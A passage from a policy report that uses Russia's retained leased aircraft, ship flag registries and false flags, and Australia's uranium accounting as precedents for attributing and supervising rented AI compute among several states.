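In law, the suspension grounded the whole fleet, because the Chicago Convention requires an aircraft on an international flight to carry a valid certificate of airworthiness. It did not change who owned the aircraft or where they were registered, and Bermuda had nobody in Russia who could stop them from taking off.

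### What Russia did

By then Russia had already acted to keep the aircraft in the country. Penningtons Manches Cooper, a law firm that acted for one of the insurers, describes the sequence in *Billions up in the air* (2025). Lessors began demanding their aircraft back on 26 February. On 5 March Russia's aviation agency recommended that airlines stop flying leased aircraft out of the country from the next day, because foreign authorities might seize them. On 10 March Government Resolution 311 banned the export of foreign-leased aircraft and engines. Further legislation let the agency issue its own airworthiness certificates for them.

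On 18 March Russia told Bermuda that it was suspending the Article 83 bis agreement immediately. Responsibility for licensing and the rules of the air returned to Bermuda as State of Registry. The main effect was that a Russian licence no longer entitled a pilot to fly a Bermuda-registered aircraft. The Bermuda Civil Aviation Authority thought this had little practical significance because it had already grounded the aircraft.

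Bermuda now had full legal responsibility for an airline fleet that it could not inspect. In practice, Russia's aviation agency was the only authority monitoring the aircraft's condition, and their airworthiness certificates were automatically renewed to the end of the year when they moved to the Russian register, The Insider reported.

### Aircraft on two registers

Decree 411, in force from 23 March, allowed Russian airlines to register aircraft leased from "unfriendly" countries without first showing that the aircraft had left their old register. ICAO's *Infractions of the Convention on International Civil Aviation by the Russian Federation* (2022) gives examples, including a Boeing 777, serial number 28515, that was EI-UNL on the Irish register and RA73279 on the Russian one. Russia's transport minister, Vitaly Savelyev, told the upper house of parliament that returning the leased aircraft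 would leave Russia without aviation.

It is hard to say how many aircraft were on two registers. In March, Savelyev said almost 800 had been transferred. AVweb's *ICAO Tells Russia To Stop Registering Foreign-Owned Airliners* put the number on two registers at about 450 in June, and The Insider counted 560 on both the Russian and Bermudian registers on 13 September. Russia demanded that Bermuda end the duplication by removing the aircraft from its register. Bermuda refused because it deregisters an aircraft only when the owner asks. Ireland had the same policy, and both published lists of the aircraft so that other countries could recognise them.

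ICAO responded more slowly. It reminded states of their safety duties on 11 March and asked Russia on 28 March how it made sure that aircraft had left their previous registers. Russia supplied no evidence that they had. On 15 June ICAO issued a Significant Safety Concern, which warns all member states about an immediate safety risk. A week later the ICAO Council found that Russia had broken the Convention. The Assembly condemned the double registration that autumn, in a text reproduced in ICAO's *Resolution Adopted at the 41st Session of the Assembly* (2023).

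Russia disputes the finding. In *ICAO Policies and Procedures for Assigning the Significant Safety Concern Status (SSC)* (2025), it called the warning political and asked the Assembly to rescind the resolution. It pointed out that ICAO had not done a new on-site audit, and that Russia's accident rate for 2020–2024 was 1.6 per million departures, against an average of 2.0 for ICAO members. It also objected that the warning covered airworthiness in Russia generally, although thousands of its aircraft were on only one register. That objection seems fair, but the accident rate does not address the charge of double registration, which was about which state could validly certify the aircraft. Russia lost its seat on the ICAO Council in 2022, and in 2025 it got 87 of the 93 votes it needed to return, according to AVweb's *Russia ICAO Rejoin Bid Blocked*.

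ICAO could warn and condemn, but only national authorities could ground the aircraft, and they did so unevenly. China banned double-registered aircraft from its airspace, but Ural Airlines flew to Tajikistan and Kyrgyzstan in spring 2022 with aircraft whose certificates Bermuda had suspended, and Aeroflot flew one such aircraft from Sri Lanka to Moscow on 6 June.

### When were the aircraft lost?

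The lessors claimed on their insurance, so a court had to decide when and why they had lost the aircraft. Mr Justice Butcher gave judgment in London on 11 June 2025 on 147 aircraft and 16 separate engines, with an insured value of more than $4.5 billion. Each lessor had "war risks" cover, which included seizure or detention by a government, and "all risks" cover for most other causes. The all-risks insurers would have to pay if the airlines had kept the aircraft as a commercial decision, and the war-risks insurers would have to pay if the Russian government was the cause.

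The judge held that the lessors lost the aircraft on 10 March 2022, when Resolution 311 banned their export, and that the war-risks insurers must pay. He treated the earlier measures as temporary restraints and the resolution as the government's definitive step. He expected the airlines to obey it whatever they thought of it, because Russia is an authoritarian state. His date for the loss is two days before Bermuda grounded the fleet and eight days before Russia suspended the agreement.

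The distinction mattered for AerCap, the world's largest aircraft lessor, because its war-risks cover was limited to $1.2 billion. AerCap won just over $1 billion, about half of what it had sought under its all-risks cover, according to Claims Journal's *War Risks Insurers Win Bid to Appeal UK Ruling on Jets Lost* (2026).

The date of the loss, and whether it was total, are still in dispute. On 31 March 2026 the Court of Appeal gave war-risks insurers permission to appeal on all their grounds and ordered a five-day hearing (Oddy, *Russian Aircraft Policy Claims*, 2026). The insurers argue, among other things, that the judge should have assessed the loss as of 9 June 2022, when proceedings began, and that the loss was not total because the lessors might still sell the aircraft through a settlement. Later events give the second argument some support, since Russian airlines settled lessors'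 claims on 204 of the 407 aircraft still in dispute between 2022 and 2025 (Meduza, *Russia moves to let airlines keep flying foreign-leased planes they never returned*, 2026).

A separate trial, due to begin in October 2026, concerns insurance that the airlines had arranged themselves. Russian insurers had passed most of that risk to reinsurers in London and elsewhere. Law360's *New Russia Aircraft Trial Tests Claims Against Reinsurers* reports that the reinsurers will argue Russian law prevents lessors from claiming against them directly.

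### Paper authority and physical possession

Bermuda's legal authority still gave other states a reason to refuse the aircraft, and owners kept a title that foreign courts would recognise. Authorities outside Russia seized 78 aircraft. But this worked only where a government that accepted the lessor's or Bermuda's claim could reach the aircraft. Inside Russia, the Russian government held the aircraft and decided who flew them.

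Keeping responsibility for airworthiness also helped Bermuda. If it had transferred that duty too, Russia could have continued to certify the aircraft with Bermuda's agreement, and Bermuda would have had to end the transfer before grounding any of them.

Sanctions on parts and technical support slowly took aircraft out of service in Russia. By October 2026, more than four years after the sanctions began, nearly a fifth of the aircraft of Russia's largest airlines were out of service, twice the normal rate, according to Euronews' *Russia asks Vietnam for planes as seized Western fleet falls apart* (2026). Meduza reported that Russia's transport ministry has drafted an extension to the end of 2028 for the rules that let airlines keep foreign-leased aircraft.

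### The same break with rented chips

An airline takes a leased aircraft to its own country, whereas a tenant that rents compute usually uses chips that stay in another country. The discussion below applies the Russian case to the standard rental, in which State A is the supplier state, the cloud operator is from State B, the chips are in State C, and the tenant's ultimate parent is in State D.

Suppose first that State D falls out with the other three. It has no hardware to keep, and State C can order the cloud operator to cut off the tenant or can shut off the power directly. The operator already has the chips when it terminates a rental, unlike a lessor that terminated a Russian lease and still had to get its aircraft back.

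If State C had transferred the tenant checks to State D under a compute version of Article 83 bis, responsibility for them would return to State C. Unlike Bermuda, State C could resume the checks on site, but it would have trouble questioning the ultimate parent's managers in State D.

Cutting off the tenant's access does not undo the computing already done. If access ended halfway through the 90 days, the tenant would have used 6.48 million chip-hours, enough for about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations on the earlier assumptions. That is more than ten times the MIRI draft's ceiling for a training run. If the tenant had already copied its trained model out of the data centre, State D would keep the benefit. An agreement that counted the compute against State D should therefore leave the used chip-hours on its account and stop adding to them once access ended.

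A dispute between States B and C is much closer to the Russian case. State C can send police to the site, forbid the removal of the chips and order local staff to keep them running. The cloud operator might lock the servers or erase data remotely before losing its connection, which a lessor cannot do to an aircraft. But State C could disconnect the site first, and with enough skilled staff might be able to install its own software. The remote cut-off, a strong protection against a tenant, is therefore weaker against a host state.

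State A could refuse to supply spare parts, repairs and software updates, but the Russian fleet suggests that this might take years to have much effect. The 10,000 chips in the standard rental, running at half their peak speed, would pass the MIRI ceiling on the third day. The chips would also never have to visit another country, where someone might seize them. Sanctions could make supervision worse, as they did for Bermuda, if they forced the cloud operator to stop the maintenance and monitoring that showed how State C was using the chips.

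The five attribution rules hold up differently in the two cases:

| If the compute goes to the state … | State D breaks with the others and the tenant loses access | State C seizes the site from the cloud operator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| where the chips stand | State C still answers for the site and can inspect it | State C answers for chips it really controls, but may refuse to report them |
| of the cloud operator | State B still answers for a company that runs the chips | State B answers for chips it cannot reach, as Bermuda did for its aircraft |
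| where the tenant is registered | State C's charge for this tenant stops | State C's charge is right only by coincidence, because the tenant has lost the chips |
| of the ultimate parent | State D's charge stops, but it may keep the trained model | State D should stop paying for compute its company no longer has |
| whose export conditions apply | State A's position does not change | State A still has its conditions on paper and can withhold parts and updates |

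Location is the most robust basis for supervision when cooperation between states breaks down, because only the state where the site is located can inspect it without another's consent. Each state's compute total, however, has to follow actual use. Otherwise State B could go on reporting seized chips that State C also counted, much as Bermuda and Russia listed the same aircraft. State A's consent to a new user would still matter in law, but State C could proceed without it.

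The parties would also have to agree on when control changed hands. In the Russian case, restraints applied to some aircraft from 26 February and to all the relevant aircraft from 5 March, and the export ban followed on 10 March. In the 12 days between the first and last of those dates, the 10,000 chips would provide 2.88 million chip-hours, or roughly 5 × 10²⁴ operations at half speed. That is five times the MIRI ceiling, so a dispute over the date could decide which state had to answer for an illegal training run. The London court took more than three years to set a date for the aircraft, and the insurers are still contesting it.

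## Ship registries, bareboat charters and false flags

Maritime law depends on registration even more than aviation law does, because a ship can spend weeks on the high seas, where no state is sovereign, while an aircraft lands in some state's territory after every flight. On the high seas, the state that registered the ship, called its flag state, is normally the only one with authority over it. Owners can choose their flag almost freely, so shipping provides a long record of what happens when companies choose the government that supervises them.

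### What a flag does

Three articles of the Convention on the Law of the Sea (United Nations, 1982) contain most of the system. Article 91 lets every state decide which ships may fly its flag, and a ship has the nationality of that flag. The article also requires a "genuine link between the State and the ship" but doesn't explain what that means.

Article 92 allows a ship only one flag at a time and gives the flag state exclusive jurisdiction over it on the high seas, apart from exceptions in treaties. A ship may not change its flag during a voyage or in a port of call, except after a real transfer of ownership or a change of registry. If it switches between two flags for convenience, other states can treat it as having no nationality.

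In return, Article 94 requires the flag state to "effectively exercise its jurisdiction and control in administrative ...". This means keeping a register, surveying ships, ensuring that crews are qualified and following generally accepted international rules, most of which come from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping. If another state has clear grounds to believe that the flag state is neglecting a ship, it can report the facts to the flag state, which must then investigate and, if appropriate, fix the problem.

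The flag state's exclusive jurisdiction is broad, as Heidar (2026) explains in *The Law of the Sea and the International Regulation of Shipping*. Heidar is president of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), the permanent court that the Convention created. The tribunal ruled on the case of the *Norstar*, a Panamanian tanker that refuelled yachts on the high seas. Spain arrested the ship in Palma de Mallorca at the request of Italy, which suspected tax fraud. The tribunal held that a state breaches the freedom of navigation if it extends its criminal and customs laws to foreign ships' lawful activities on the high seas, even if it waits until the ship is in port to enforce them.

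There are a few exceptions. Any state may seize a pirate ship, and under Article 110 a warship may board a vessel it reasonably suspects of having no nationality.

A flag state is not automatically to blame when one of its ships breaks the rules. In a 2015 advisory opinion on illegal fishing in other states' waters, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea called the flag state's duty one of due diligence. The state must prohibit the illegal fishing, have some means of monitoring and enforcing the ban, and investigate complaints. A state that has done its utmost has met its obligation, even if a ship still fishes illegally.

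### What counts as a genuine link

The tribunal interpreted the "genuine link" in two cases about tankers arrested off West Africa. In autumn 1997 Guinea seized the *Saiga*, which flew the flag of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and later convicted its master. When Saint Vincent sued, Guinea argued that it did not have to recognise the ship's nationality, because a flag state cannot carry out its duties without jurisdiction over the ship's owner or operator. Saint Vincent pointed out that a local company represented the owner. It also cited yearly surveys by classification societies, the private bodies that inspect ships on behalf of governments.

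ITLOS's *M/V "SAIGA" (No. 2)* (1999) rejected Guinea's argument, largely because of the treaty's drafting history. In 1956 the UN's International Law Commission had proposed a genuine link as a condition "for purposes of recognition" of a ship's nationality by other states. The 1958 Convention on the High Seas kept the link but dropped those words, and the 1982 text did the same. The tribunal also noted that Article 94 allows a dissatisfied state to complain to the flag state, but not to ignore the flag. It concluded that the link is meant to make flag states perform their duties better, and that other states cannot use it to challenge a registration.

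The second ship was the *Virginia G*, a Panamanian-flagged tanker that Guinea-Bissau arrested on 21 August 2009 for refuelling foreign fishing vessels in its exclusive economic zone, the belt of sea in which a coastal state controls fishing. Guinea-Bissau confiscated the ship six days later, according to ITLOS's *Judgment in the M/V "Virginia G" Case (Panama/Guinea-Bissau)* (2014). It argued in court that the ship flew a flag of convenience because neither the owner nor the crew came from Panama. The full judgment, *M/V “VIRGINIA G”*, went further than the earlier judgment. It held that a state may register a ship without first showing any link to it, but must exercise effective control over the ship once it is registered, and that "this is the meaning of 'genuine link'".

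According to the judgment, Guinea-Bissau's fisheries authorities explained the ship's release in 2010 by saying that it was a danger to navigation where it lay and that they valued their country's friendship with Spain. The ship flew Panama's flag but belonged to a Spanish company. Guinea-Bissau evidently cared more about the owner's government than about the flag state.

Critics say these judgments support flags of convenience, but the tribunal's reading can be defended on practical grounds. Open registries, which accept foreign-owned ships, hold more than 70% of the world's merchant tonnage. If every coastal state could decide for itself that a ship had no link to its flag state, most of the fleet would have a doubtful nationality. Heidar also thinks the two cases decided less than people suppose. They settled that a state cannot disregard a flag on its own judgment that there is no link,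 but the tribunal has not yet had to decide what happens when a flag state is unable or unwilling to control its ships.

### The 1986 registration convention

The *United Nations Convention on Conditions for Registration of Ships* (1986), from the UN's trade and development body, UNCTAD, tried to specify what the link between a ship and its flag state should involve. A flag state would have had to require either some national ownership of its ships or a "satisfactory part" of the crew to be its nationals or residents. The shipowning company would have needed an office in the flag state, or at least a representative there who could answer legal claims. The register would have had to identify whoever was accountable for running the ship.

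To enter into force, the convention needed 40 states together holding at least 25% of world tonnage. It has 15, the last of which, Morocco, joined in 2012, according to the status list for the United Nations' *Convention des Nations Unies sur les conditions d'immatriculation des navires* (1986). Panama has not joined. States that earned fees from foreign owners had little reason to insist on local owners or crews, and the tonnage condition gave the states with the largest fleets much influence over whether the treaty took effect.

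That is probably only part of the explanation, because the convention's obligations were mild. It set no minimum share of national ownership, and a state that chose the crewing option did not have to regulate ownership. Liberia, one of the leading open registries, joined in 2005. Some governments may have stayed out because they found the convention too strict, and the others because it was too weak to interest them.

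### Why owners choose open registries

The biggest open registries are those of Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands. Owners use them for lower taxes and the freedom to hire crews from any country, which lowers the wage bill. They also get a specialised service. Private companies run the Liberian and Marshall Islands registries, with offices in the main shipping centres, and classification societies carry out the technical surveys. In the *Virginia G* case, Panama described a similar arrangement to the tribunal, in which a recognised organisation did the yearly safety inspection and issued the technical certificates.

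Experience has mostly shown that a small state without ports or a navy can control ships that never visit it, because its registry can pay for competent inspections and strike off ships that fail them. Lawyers doubted this in the 1950s, but the Marshall Islands and Liberia have good reputations as registries despite their limited resources at home.

A flag state that tightens its rules may lose ships, and their fees, to one that does not. The revenue at stake can be small. In 2024, when about 50 ageing tankers in the Russian trade joined the Cook Islands register, the country expected to earn roughly NZ$66,000 a year from the registry, and a single lawsuit could easily cost more than that.

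Owners can also hide behind companies with no other business. FleetLeaks' *Shadow Tankers Rise* (2026) describes the *Caroline Bezengi*, a tanker built in 2001, which ran aground in a marine reserve off Oman carrying 800,000 barrels of Russian crude. Oil reached the coast, and estimates of the cleanup cost ranged from $200 million to $500 million. Oman had no one to bill because the registered owner had already dissolved, the flag state had suspended its registry for fraud, and no insurer had come forward to pay.

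### Two registers during a bareboat charter

A bareboat charter is shipping's equivalent of a dry lease. The 1986 convention defines it as the hire of a ship for a fixed period, during which the customer has "complete possession and control" and can choose the captain and crew. The convention never came into force, but its rules on changing the flag during such a charter match what many national laws allow.

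Suppose a Greek company has a ship on the Liberian register and a Philippine company charters it bareboat for three years. Liberia suspends the ship's right to fly the Liberian flag. The Philippines asks for evidence of the suspension and then enters the ship on its own register for the length of the charter. Under Article 12 of the convention, the charterer counts as the owner for registration purposes and the ship comes under full Philippine jurisdiction. Philippine officials, or the societies they appoint, survey the ship and certify its crew.

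The Greek company still owns the ship. Any bank mortgage on the ship stays on the Liberian register, and the Philippine authorities receive the details. When the hire ends, the ship can return to the Liberian flag.

Bareboat registration transfers a ship's nationality and all the flag state's duties to a second flag state. The responsible state is therefore easier to identify than after a transfer under Article 83 bis, which does not change an aircraft's nationality.

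This arrangement depends on the suspension being real. A forged or outdated document could leave a ship with two flags or none. IMO's *Guidelines on the Registration of Ships* (2026) therefore advise registries to demand proof that the previous register has removed a ship before registering it permanently. When a registry asks the previous flag state for confirmation, that state should provide it promptly.

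### Inspection in port

Other states have some protection against a flag state that enforces the rules poorly. Under port state control, inspectors board foreign ships in port, check each ship and its papers against international rules, and detain it if the faults are serious. They have the right to do this whatever flag the ship flies.

The legal basis is territorial, because a port is in a state's internal waters, where the state is sovereign. In the *Norstar* case, the tribunal said that freedom of navigation does not include a right to leave port for the high seas. Article 218 of the Law of the Sea Convention goes further and allows a port state to prosecute a visiting ship for illegal discharges on the high seas.

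Port inspections also give a conscientious flag state information about ships it rarely sees. The IMO guidelines recommend that registries track inspection results and monitor ships more closely after repeated deficiencies or detentions. If that does not help, the registry can remove the ship from its register.

But a ship has to come into port for any of this to happen. Tankers carrying sanctioned oil tend to avoid the internal waters of states that might detain them, and often transfer their cargo to another ship at sea.

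### Sanctioned tankers and false flags

These tankers form what officials call the shadow fleet. It grew quickly after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and Western governments restricted trade in Russian oil. FleetLeaks cites one estimate of about 1,000 ships, or 15–20% of the world's tankers. Many are old and have owners who are hard to trace.

The larger open registries struck off or refused some of these ships, often at the request of a sanctioning government, and the owners moved to newer registries. Gabon's registry, which a company in the United Arab Emirates ran for the government, was the fastest-growing in the world by tonnage in 2024. The EU and the United Kingdom sanctioned that company in July 2025. Comoros, which had also attracted such tankers, withdrew its private operators' authority and had the government issue all certificates.

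Some owners then turned to false flags, where a ship claims the flag of a state that never registered it. Ship & Bunker's *IMO Calls for Coordinated Action Against Fraudulent Ship Registries* (2026) reports that criminals set up a convincing website, pose as a country's maritime administration and sell forged certificates, sometimes in the name of countries that have no international registry. The maritime data company Windward has identified 20 fraudulent registries, according to Riviera's *New guidelines on ship registration aim to cut fraudulent registration*.

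Counts of falsely flagged ships seem to contradict each other. *IMO Identifies Nearly 600 Ships Flying False Flags as Maritime Fraud Expands* (Schuler, 2026) reports that the IMO's list had 587 ships in November 2026, nearly 11% more than in April. Figures from Windward and the data company Kpler, cited in FleetLeaks' *Maritime Risk Soars* (2026), also point to a large problem. But a count by the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA), a think tank, fell by more than half, according to FleetLeaks' *Europe's Crackdown on False-Flagged Ships Yields Results* (2026).

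| Who counted | Which ships | Number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IMO | Ships of any kind listed as falsely flying a state's flag | 529 in April 2026, 587 in November 2026 |
| Kpler | Ships at risk of using false flags | 157 in November 2025, 354 in October 2026 |
| Windward | Iranian-linked ships with fake identities | 278 between August and November 2026 |
| CREA | Shadow-fleet ships under false flags | 101 in October 2025, 45 in June 2026 |

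The difference is mostly in coverage. CREA tracks the shadow fleet that carries Russia's oil, which European governments have been pursuing. The IMO list covers every trade and grows when a flag state reports a fraud, so better reporting also makes it longer. A ship keeps its "false flag" mark until it joins a new register, according to IMO's *Legal Committee work on fraudulent registration of ships*. When the Democratic Republic of the Congo first raised the problem with the committee in 2017, it knew of about 73 ships misusing its flag. Almost 40 states have now reported such cases. It therefore seems likely that false flags have become rarer in the Russian trade and more common elsewhere.

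A ship that flies a false flag instead of registering properly lacks the protection of a flag state, so other states can board it. European and British authorities boarded and detained about 13 tankers in their coastal waters in the first half of 2026. On 1 December, Schuler reports, an EU naval force stopped the sanctioned tanker *Soufia 1* in the Arabian Sea under Article 110 and confirmed from its papers that it was stateless.

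Many owners have moved their ships to a flag that will protect them. Between January 2025 and June 2026, 107 vessels joined the Russian register, which grew from 280 to 382, according to CREA's *Russian flag refuge* (2026). Most of the vessels that switched were already under sanctions, and the moves peaked in December 2025, during a US campaign, according to The Insider's *More than 100 “shadow fleet” oil tankers have switched* (2026).

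Russia is now responsible for ships that previously had a false or nominal flag, so the attribution is more accurate. But supervision may be no better, because Russia wants the oil delivered. Other navies have also lost a legal ground for boarding the ships.

Article 92 does little to prevent a last-minute switch. It prohibits changing flag during a voyage but makes an exception for a real change of registry, and a tanker under a false flag has no nationality to change. A stateless tanker pursued by a warship could acquire a genuine flag before the boarding party reached it. The warship's government and the new flag state would then have to argue about which moment determined the tanker's status, much as the insurers of the aircraft in Russia argued over the date of the loss.

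The IMO has so far responded with guidelines that are not legally binding, which its Legal Committee approved in April 2026. Under them, registries should find out who really owns a ship, confirm its identity from its permanent IMO number, and put their certificates online so that anyone can check them. A ship's Continuous Synopsis Record, which has been compulsory for years, lists each change of flag, owner and manager. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Major Reform of Ship Registration Process* notes that no binding international framework governs the registration of ships. The guidelines should help registries that want to do the job properly, but a registry that makes its money from ships no one else will take can ignore them.

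### A register for the standard rental

In the standard rental, a State B cloud operator runs 10,000 chips in State C and rents 6,000 of them to the local subsidiary of a State D company. If an AI agreement copied shipping, the owner of a computing cluster could register it with any state willing to take it. That state would supervise the cluster and count its chip-hours in its own total.

The cloud operator owns the chips, so it would make the choice. It might pick its home state, but could also pick State E, which has no other connection with the rental. All of the site's 21.6 million chip-hours would then be on State E's account. State D's total would not change, even though a State D company had used 12.96 million of those chip-hours.

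Such registrations would be valuable if each state had a compute budget, because a state with no AI industry would not need its budget and could sell the use of it. In shipping, by contrast, no treaty limits how much tonnage a flag state may register, so Liberia gives up nothing when it registers another ship.

The sale does little harm if the agreement aims only to limit the world total, because State E has that much less to use or sell, but it defeats an agreement meant to stop one country from getting ahead of another. Supervision would suffer in both cases, because State E would depend on fees from operators who could move to a less strict register.

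The agreement could require a genuine link between the cluster and the state, but the tribunal's two cases suggest that this requirement alone would achieve very little. Guinea and Guinea-Bissau both lost because nothing in the Convention lets other states disregard a flag when the link is missing. An agreement on compute would have to define the link, perhaps as the operator's principal place of business, and specify what happens when it is missing. For example, the chip-hours could go back to the host state's account.

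Bareboat registration looks more promising, since registration moves to the user's state for the length of the hire. State E would suspend its registration of the 6,000 chips, and the tenant's state would register them for 90 days. But under the 1986 rules, only a state where the charterer is based can grant the temporary flag. If the subsidiary signs the contract, the chip-hours would be attributed to State C. They would be attributed to State D only if the parent company signed.

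It is also doubtful that the tenant is a bareboat charterer, because even a tenant of bare servers never takes possession of them. In that respect the rental is more like a time charter, in which the owner's crew sails the ship and the customer decides where it goes. A time charter does not change the ship's flag, so on this reading the tenant would not affect attribution.

| If the agreement uses … | Who can influence the result | Tenant's 12.96 million chip-hours | The other 8.64 million |
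| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| an open register, with State E chosen | Cloud operator | E | E |
| a register tied to the operator's principal place of business | Cloud operator, by moving its headquarters | B | B |
| bareboat registration, signed by the subsidiary | Tenant's corporate group | C | E |
| bareboat registration, signed by the parent | Tenant's corporate group | D | E |
| the host state's register | Whoever picks the site | C | C |

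The bareboat rows assume that State E holds the underlying registration.

### A building that never leaves port

Ships need flags because no state has territorial authority on the high seas, but a data centre is always within some state's territory. Whichever state has registered the chips, State C, as the host, is like a port state dealing with a ship that never leaves. The cloud operator has no right comparable to freedom of navigation that it could invoke against State C's inspectors.

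State E could have exclusive authority only if State C agreed to give up some of its own, as a few states have done in hosting agreements for data centres. Without such an agreement, registration in State E would determine little more than whose account the chip-hours went to.

Port state control is therefore a better model for supervision than flag state control. The agreement could oblige every host state to inspect all large clusters on its territory to a common standard, regardless of who owns or rents them. Shadow tankers avoid port inspections by staying at sea, which a data centre cannot do.

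A complaint to State E under a rule like Article 94 would also take too long. If State E spent 30 days investigating an illegal training run, the 6,000 chips would perform about 7.7 × 10²⁴ operations in that time, assuming as before that they are H100s running at half speed. That is more than seven times the ceiling in the MIRI draft. State C could stop the run on the day it found out. Under a due diligence standard, State E might still escape blame for the delay if it had suitable laws and had investigated in good faith.

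False registration of chips would do less damage than false registration of ships. If the cloud operator forged its State E papers, State C could still find the chips, and the agreement could make State C responsible for any cluster without a valid registration. The totals could still be wrong if the same chips were on two registers or on none. Shipping has useful remedies for this, including permanent identity numbers and proof of removal from the old register. A record like the Continuous Synopsis Record could stay with the hardware and list each owner, operator and tenant. It would also have to name the ultimate parent, because otherwise the record for the Glomfjord chips would have stopped at Spring (SG) Pte. Ltd.

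Relying on the host state still leaves companies some choice of jurisdiction. An operator can build in a permissive country, but that takes land, a great deal of electricity and probably years of work, whereas a shipowner can change flag with some paperwork. Tenants can move much faster than operators. If the parent in State D disliked State C's inspections, it could rent its next 6,000 chips elsewhere, so State C would face some of the same pressure to be lenient that flag states do.

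State A, the supplier state, has no role in this model. A country has no say in which flags a ship later flies or which companies charter it just because the ship was built there.

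## How Australia keeps account of uranium it has exported

Uranium exporters keep some control over what happens to their product, unlike countries that build ships. Australia's conditions still apply to its uranium after it has passed through several other countries and after a reactor has turned part of it into plutonium. The Australian Safeguards and Non-proliferation Office (ASNO) keeps the accounts that make this possible. Safeguards are checks that civilian nuclear material does not end up in weapons.

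### From India's test to Canadian and Australian conditions

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device containing plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied. India had promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, and it called the explosion peaceful. No international inspectors were checking the reactor.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already inspected nuclear sites, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) obliged members without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. India had not joined the treaty, but even in countries that had, the IAEA could not give suppliers everything they wanted. A state under IAEA safeguards may separate plutonium from spent fuel or sell uranium to a neighbour, as long as it declares the activity and the material stays under inspection. It can also withdraw from the treaty.

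Canada tightened its export conditions in December 1974. In December 1976 it limited new nuclear exports to states that had joined the NPT or accepted equivalent safeguards on all their nuclear activities. It stopped uranium shipments to the European Community and Japan in 1977 while it renegotiated their agreements. Australia was then deciding whether to expand its uranium mining, and introduced its own export policy on 24 May 1977, according to an ASNO timeline.

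### What the customer agrees to

DFAT's *Safeguards on Australian Uranium Exports*, a text of 2000–01 from Australia's foreign ministry, sets out the usual conditions. The customer country may use the uranium only for peaceful purposes and must keep it under IAEA safeguards. It needs Australia's consent before it does any of the following:

- sends the material to a third country
- enriches it to 20% or more in uranium-235, the isotope that splits most easily
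- reprocesses it, which means separating the plutonium and leftover uranium from spent fuel

Ordinary power reactors use uranium enriched to 3% to 5%, so a request to enrich above 20% would need explaining. Reprocessing is sensitive because plutonium is much easier to use in a bomb once it is separated from the spent fuel.

The customer must also protect the material physically to an international standard and accept fallback safeguards if the IAEA's cease to apply. If the customer breaks the agreement, Australia can stop supplying it and have the material removed. The Carnegie Endowment (2015) found similar conditions in nearly all of Australia's agreements and considered them an important reason for tracking the uranium. For example, Australia cannot exercise a right of consent over reprocessing unless it knows which spent fuel the right covers.

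Australia can consent in advance to a programme of reprocessing instead of deciding on each batch separately. By 2000–01 it had done so under five agreements, with France, Japan, Sweden, Switzerland and Euratom (the European Atomic Energy Community).

Australia also restricts who can buy its uranium. A state without nuclear weapons must have all its nuclear activities under IAEA safeguards, and the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT must promise by treaty to use Australian material only for peaceful purposes. India fits neither category. According to ASNO, Australian uranium sent to India may go only to civil facilities under IAEA safeguards. Australia supplies Taiwan under an agreement with the United States.

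### Which uranium is Australian?

A Japanese power company that buys Australian uranium might have it converted to a gas in Canada, enriched in France, made into fuel in Japan and reprocessed in Britain, a route DFAT describes as fairly normal. The uranium mixes with uranium from other mines at the conversion and enrichment plants, and after that no instrument can identify the Australian atoms.

Australia therefore attaches its conditions to a quantity of material, which it calls Australian Obligated Nuclear Material (AONM). AONM is all nuclear material subject to one of Australia's bilateral agreements. It includes plutonium made from Australian uranium, even though the original shipment contained no plutonium. Two accounting rules determine how much of a mixture counts as AONM.

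Under the equivalence principle, when AONM loses its separate identity in a process, an equal quantity of the same substance takes its place. If a conversion plant puts 30 t of Australian-obligated uranium into a tank with 70 t of other natural uranium, then 30 t of the contents is AONM, and it does not matter which 30 t. The substitute must be at least as good as the original, so depleted uranium, which remains after enrichment has removed much of the uranium-235, cannot replace natural uranium. Equivalence also allows companies to exchange obligations between two stocks without moving either.

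The proportionality principle applies when a plant or reactor turns the mixture into other materials. If 30% of the input is AONM, 30% of each resulting material is too. Without this rule, an enrichment company could assign the whole Australian obligation to its depleted uranium, which few people want, and sell the enriched uranium free of conditions.

### A batch of 100 tonnes

Suppose that an enrichment plant takes in 100 t of natural uranium, of which 30 t is AONM. Natural uranium contains 0.711% uranium-235. The plant enriches part of it to 4.5% and leaves the rest, known as tails, at 0.25%. Since the plant neither creates nor destroys uranium-235, the amount of product follows from the three percentages:

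product = feed × (feed % − tails %) ÷ (product % − tails %)

= 100 × (0.711 − 0.25) ÷ (4.5 − 0.25) ≈ 10.85 t

The other 89.15 t is tails. Under proportionality, about 3.25 t of the product and 26.75 t of the tails are Australian-obligated, which is 30% of each.

The product then spends several years in a reactor. By the end, in assumed round numbers, 5% of its weight has undergone fission (the splitting of atoms, which releases energy), 1% has become plutonium and 94% is still uranium. Australia's share of both the plutonium and the remaining uranium is again 30%.

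| Material | Whole batch | Australian-obligated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Natural uranium going in | 100 t | 30 t |
| Enriched uranium, 4.5% | 10.85 t | 3.25 t |
| Depleted uranium, 0.25% | 89.15 t | 26.75 t |
| Uranium in the spent fuel | 10.2 t | 3.06 t |
| Plutonium in the spent fuel | 108 kg | 33 kg |

The fragments of the split atoms are no use in a weapon, so they leave the account. That removes about 0.16 t from Australia's 30 t. Nearly all the rest is depleted uranium, which remains obligated and may sit in storage for decades.

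The plutonium is the smallest entry in the table but matters most. The IAEA uses 8 kg as the approximate amount needed for one bomb, so Australia's 33 kg would be enough for four. To reprocess the fuel, the power company would need Australia's consent for that 33 kg, even though the plutonium formed in a foreign reactor years after Australia sold the uranium.

### Several states' conditions on one batch

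Some suppliers, mainly the United States and Canada according to DFAT, also attach obligations to material they improve. AONM that an American plant enriches becomes US-obligated as well, and whoever uses it must comply with both countries' agreements. DFAT describes such overlapping obligations as common.

Suppose that the plant in the example is American, and that 50 t of the remaining feed is Canadian-obligated while 20 t has no obligation. Australia's account would contain 3.25 t of the enriched uranium and Canada's 5.42 t. The United States would list all 10.85 t. The three accounts would total about 19.5 t, although the batch weighs 10.85 t.

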